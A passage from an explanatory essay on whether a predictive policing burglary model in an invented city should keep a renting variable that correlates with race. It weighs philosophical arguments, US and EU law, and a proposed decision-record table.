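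### Keeping it to protect victims

Removing the variable would take patrols away from cells where more non-white households are burgled. A city that did this to promote racial equality would be withdrawing patrols from some of the people it meant to help, many of whom want them. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did.

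Einarsson and colleagues say a core question is whether independent evidence shows that some ethnic groups are concentrated in a city's high-crime areas. If so, they argue, developers must take that into account before removing a neutral variable that correlates with race. Their example, however, is crime reports, which are direct evidence about crime at a place. A high renter share is much weaker evidence about crime on any particular street, so developers need separate evidence to justify keeping it.

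US victim surveys give some support for keeping renting as a variable, because they have usually found higher burglary rates among tenants than among homeowners. Police records may understate the difference if uninsured tenants are less likely to report burglaries. A local victim survey that found the same pattern would considerably strengthen the case for keeping renting.

The main reply is that the benefits and harms often fall on different members of the same group. A family that avoids a burglary benefits, while a young man whom officers stop on his way home is harmed, even if both are Black and live in the same building. The National Academies committee describes a related problem with searches. If young Black men did carry drugs more often, police could minimise drug carrying by stopping them more often, until searches of Black and white men found drugs equally often. Even with such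 accurate targeting, young Black men who carried nothing would face more searches than young white men who carried nothing.

A benefit also does less to justify a burden if the people meant to receive it don't want it. The poll is some evidence that most Black residents want police nearby, but its question was about police presence, not stops or software, and 19% wanted less. A majority at a neighbourhood meeting can accept patrols for themselves, but not on behalf of the minority who expect to be stopped.

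### Dropping it because of past discrimination

Even if renting predicts burglary accurately, the city may have a reason not to use it. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman traces this reason to how the renting pattern came about. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she argues that a person or institution compounds an injustice when they take the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting and so make its harm worse.

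One of her examples is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she has suffered domestic abuse and is therefore more likely to die. The price may be accurate, but the abuse now costs her money as well. In another, an applicant lacks skills because the state underfunded her school, so an employer turns her down. The employer didn't cause the underfunding and doesn't mention it, but still bases the decision on its effects.

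Renting fits the second example, since it partly reflects the past exclusion of Black families from home ownership. If the city sends more police to a neighbourhood because its residents rent, and the police make life there worse, the city adds to the harm of that exclusion. Better crime data would not answer this objection. Hellman separates injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased arrests, from injustice that accurate data record, such as unequal pay, and holds that acting on either kind of data can compound the injustice behind it.

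The principle gives a reason against using a variable, but Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh it. She also accepts that it may change decisions only at the margin, for instance between two job applicants whose skills are nearly equal. Renting is a marginal case in the invented city, since using it adds 8 burglaries to the 232 that the map already covers. If it added 80, that benefit might well outweigh the principle.

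The principle is harder to apply to patrols than to insurance, because a patrol is partly a service, while a higher premium is plainly a harm. The model also scores cells rather than people, and one cell may contain both a white student and a Black family whose grandparents could not get a mortgage. The patrol affects both, although Hellman's argument concerns the family more than the student.

Removing the renting variable would not necessarily avoid the wrong either. In another example, a lender stops using salary, which reflects job discrimination, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Hellman points out that discrimination may have shaped those too. A patrol model that replaces renting with median rent has the same problem.

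Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, accepts that accurate predictions can be objectionable but rejects this explanation of why. Eidelson argues that the problem is that inequality currently follows race. That pattern feeds stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage in isolated communities, and accurate selection tends to reproduce it. The case for reducing the pattern would be just as strong if no injustice had caused it.

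This makes the answer depend on consequences, and it can favour a variable that increases a disparity. Eidelson describes a bank whose cautious lending rules exclude most Black applicants. If looser rules led many of the new borrowers into foreclosure, the cautious rules might be better for racial equality despite their unequal results. By the same reasoning, renting should stay in the model if the burglaries prevented by including it matter more to non-white residents than the extra stops, and it should be removed if the stops lead to arrest records that make people lose jobs.

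The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, doubts that a disadvantage in one area is unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. American cities do not fit that condition well, given the gaps in income and housing between their residents. The paper also argues, more usefully here, that if any inequality between groups is unjust in itself, then making the better-off group worse off would reduce injustice even if it helped nobody. This is known as levelling down. A city would come close to levelling down if it cancelled useful patrols in non-white cells to equalise a ratio and did not use the officers elsewhere.

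### Judging it by what officers do when they arrive

All these arguments depend on what officers do on patrol. The 35 extra stops in the invented city come from assuming one stop in every 50 patrols. If officers only parked for 15 minutes with their lights on, there would be no extra stops and much of the burden would disappear. If the city used the scores to offer free window locks, the non-white cells would benefit more, and few people would object to the use of renting to find them.

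Atlantic City, New Jersey, tried something close to this. It used a model to pick high-risk places covering about 1% of its land. Civic groups and the city government improved security there while the police added patrols. Crime in the city was 36% lower in 2017 than in 2016, although a comparison of two years can't show what caused the fall.

The weakness of this approach is that a department can promise one tactic and use another. Officers may also treat a score for a place as information about the people in it. This happened in Chicago with ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detector, according to a letter from EPIC, a US privacy group, to Attorney General Merrick Garland. The city's inspector general found officers citing the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their grounds for stopping people and patting them down. A burglary forecast is less alarming than a report of gunfire,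 but an officer could use it in the same way.

The department therefore has to check what its officers do. ResourceRouter records the time, place and tactics of each directed patrol, according to Einarsson and colleagues, so a department that uses it can publish the number of stops, searches and fines in flagged cells. If officers fill in the tactics themselves, an auditor should compare a sample of their entries with body-camera footage or stop records.

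### Objecting to poverty as a basis for policing

Another view is that the police should not watch people more closely because they are poor, whatever their race. Yang and Dobbie quote the law professor Sonja Starr, who wrote that using such variables in sentencing "amounts to overt discrimination based on demographic and socioeconomic status". They also quote Eric Holder, then attorney general, who warned against basing sentences on a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood.

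Starr and Holder were concerned with punishment. A police patrol isn't a punishment, but part of their objection still applies. Residents can't lower their area's poverty rate by obeying the law, and a law-abiding tenant gets the same police attention as everyone else in the grid cell.

People who object to policing by poverty can disagree with a race audit about which variables to remove. In a city where poverty hardly correlates with race, the poverty rate would pass any proxy threshold, and the audit would not register the burden of extra patrols on poor white residents. People who object to policing by poverty would still remove the poverty rate. The case against renting is less clear, since the tenants of expensive downtown towers are not poor. The objection applies only where renting mostly identifies poor people.

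The case for keeping a poverty variable is strong when poor households suffer more crime, because ignoring poverty then leaves the people least able to replace stolen goods with less protection. It is weaker when past burglary counts predict almost as well without the variable, because police can then use the counts to send patrols to much the same victims without using anyone's income.

For the renting variable in the invented city, I would expect most of these views to recommend removal if patrols lead to stops.

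Two or three fewer burglaries a year is a small benefit for moving thousands of patrols and adding 35 stops of non-white people. The strongest reason to keep the variable would be a local survey showing that many burglaries of tenants are missing from the records. Keeping it is easy to justify if the scores are used to decide where to put locks and lighting instead of where to make stops.

### Equal protection and discriminatory intent

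The American constitutional question is narrower than the philosophical one. The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause binds police departments, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially disproportionate impact does not by itself violate equal protection. *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977) requires proof of discriminatory intent or purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court defined this as choosing a policy at least partly because of its harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

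A department that keeps renting as a variable in its burglary model, knowing that it correlates with race, would normally be acting in spite of the racial effect rather than with the intent to cause it. A challenger could still try to prove intent from circumstances. *Arlington Heights* lists evidence such as the size of the impact, the history behind the decision, the officials' own statements and departures from normal procedure. If a department sets a written limit of 0.5 on a variable's correlation with race, finds a correlation of 0.6 for renting and keeps the variable without explanation, that departure could be evidence of intent.

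In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court repeated that poverty alone is not a suspect classification, meaning one that triggers demanding judicial review. The objection to using poverty to direct policing is therefore mainly one to raise with city councils rather than federal courts.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, applies when officers stop someone in a flagged cell. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may consider it. An officer might cite the flag as proof of a high-crime area. A department can adopt a rule against this, and has good reason to, because the flag may rest partly on how many residents rent.

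### Title VI and the federal retreat

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many police departments. For decades, Justice Department regulations went further than the Constitution by barring "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. A patrol model could plausibly have counted as such a method.

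Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs can no longer enforce those regulations, but the government still can. EPIC relied on this in its letter asking Garland to investigate federal funding for ShotSpotter. EPIC cited figures showing that the sensors in Chicago covered 80% of the city's Black residents and 30% of its white residents.

That route is no longer available at the Justice Department. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). On 10 December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the effects provisions from its Title VI regulations without first asking for public comment. It said it would no longer pursue recipients of its funds for unintentional disparities. The Department of Transportation (2026), which funds some traffic policing, made the same change to its rules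 on 11 June.

Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination, and the Department of Justice accepts that unequal outcomes can help to prove intent. It also kept a regulation under which funding recipients should have data on how far minority groups benefit from their programmes. An audit of a patrol map is therefore still useful to a police department that wants to show why it made its choices, and to anyone who wants to challenge them.

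### Whether removing a variable is itself race-conscious

Changing a model to reduce racial disparities may now carry more legal risk than leaving them in place. The Department of Justice argues that liability for unintended disparities pushes institutions to investigate racial outcomes and then change them, which leads to the racial balancing that equal protection forbids. It relies on *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A government that treats people differently by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few policies pass.

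On this argument, a city that deletes renting because it correlates with race has made a decision because of race. Guidance that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in July 2025 supports a similar conclusion. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the guidance treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an institution adopts them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people by race. But Pillsbury says in a second note that the same guidance recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria, which is in tension with the December rule. A city can hardly follow that recommendation without measuring correlations with race.

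There is a good case that deleting a variable because it tracks race is not itself racial discrimination. The deletion changes the model for every cell, and two cells with the same remaining features get the same score whoever lives there. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a school's race-neutral admissions policy, although critics said officials had adopted it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The ruling is binding in only one group of states and concerns schools, so a court could see police software differently.

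The timing of a removal may matter too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding firefighters' promotion exams after seeing the results by race. It added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races while they are designing it. *Ricci* concerned employment law, but by analogy a department is safer removing variables before it deploys a model than redrawing a live map to reach a racial target.

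Yang and Dobbie argue, more boldly, that their method of holding race constant respects equal protection because it gives people who differ only in race the same prediction. But they wrote in 2020, before the admissions ruling, and a court might object to any use of race in the calculation. Mohler and colleagues' penalty looks even more open to legal challenge, because it adjusts patrols with the stated aim of equalising them between racial groups. Removing the renting variable for every cell is probably the easiest of the three to defend, especially if the department also has reasons unrelated to race, such as large survey errors or a negligible gain in accuracy from including the variable.

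### State and city rules

Some states give residents more protection than federal law does. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits state and local government from using methods of administration that have a racially discriminatory effect, and it lets individuals sue. In *Central Austin Neighborhood Association v. City of Chicago* (2013), an Illinois appeals court allowed a claim that Chicago's deployment of police left minority districts with slower responses to emergency calls. An Illinois department that keeps renting in its model could therefore give residents evidence for a complaint about too much policing, while removing it could give them evidence for a complaint about too little.

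The federal government may contest state laws on disparate impact. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the April 2025 order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them.

A federal executive order of 11 December 2025 called for overriding certain state AI laws, and the administration published recommendations to Congress in March 2026. *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy*, from the Policing Project, an advocacy and research group at New York University, argues that neither affects state laws on how the police use AI. This is the group's interpretation, not a court ruling.

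A few cities have banned the software outright. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, and that Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. Santa Cruz had been an early customer of PredPol. Other cities require council approval before the police buy surveillance technology, though whether patrol software counts depends on how each ordinance defines the term.

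Most places have no specific rule on whether a flagged variable may stay. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reported in June that state legislatures and police departments were still working out how to govern AI, and that some agencies had only internal policies or guidance for particular products.

### The EU's AI Act

European law treats predictions about people differently from predictions about places. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.

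The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat place-based prediction as outside the AI Act's ban in principle, because a model that scores grid cells for burglary does not assess any particular person. They add that the ban may apply if the police then use a location's score when profiling an individual. For example, the ban could cover the system if an officer raised a man's personal risk score because he lived in a flagged cell. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

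The AI Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, but its entries on predicting crime again concern natural persons, such as the risk that someone will offend or become a victim. A purely place-based system seems to fall outside those entries too, so the renting variable could stay under the Act, at least while the scores remain attached to places.

Other European law may still apply. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, ethnic origin, social origin and property. The last two grounds provide some legal basis for objecting to policing based on poverty, which American constitutional law does not. The Charter binds national governments only when they implement EU law, so a challenge to ordinary police patrols might have to rely on national law.

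### What the decision record should contain

The record should let someone who disagrees with the decision see which fact or judgment they dispute. The audit should already give the threshold and explain how it was chosen, so the record can refer to the audit and focus on the variable. Here is a possible record for renting in the invented city.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable and use | Share of occupied homes rented, by block group; burglary model only |
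| Finding | Correlation of 0.6 with the non-white share, with its margin of error; changes 4 of 50 cells |
| Benefit | 8 more burglaries a year inside flagged cells; perhaps 2 or 3 prevented |
| Who gains and who pays | 3.3 fewer burglaries of non-white households and 0.9 more of white ones; 35 more stops of non-white people |
| Evidence from outside police records | None yet; victim survey of tenants planned |
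| Alternatives tested | Model without renting; model without renting or median rent; flagged cells for each |
| Permitted response | Visible patrols and security advice; officers may not cite a flag as grounds for a stop |
| Decision and reasons | Remove from the patrol model; keep for the free-locks programme |
| Legal check | Official texts consulted, jurisdiction, date and name of the lawyer |
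| Responsibility | Who decided, who objected and why, and any financial interest in the result |

The people deciding should write down their real reasons before the new map goes live, because a court may later read the record for evidence of intent. If they override the written threshold, they should explain why. Residents of the cells that gain or lose patrols should be able to comment first, and the record should include their objections even when the city rejects them.

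A decision to keep a variable also needs an expiry date, because new census figures, a retrained model or a change in patrol tactics can each change whether the variable is justified. The department should name in advance the results that would make it reconsider. In the invented city, those might be a stop rate above one in 50 patrols, or a survey showing that tenants suffer no more burglaries than homeowners.
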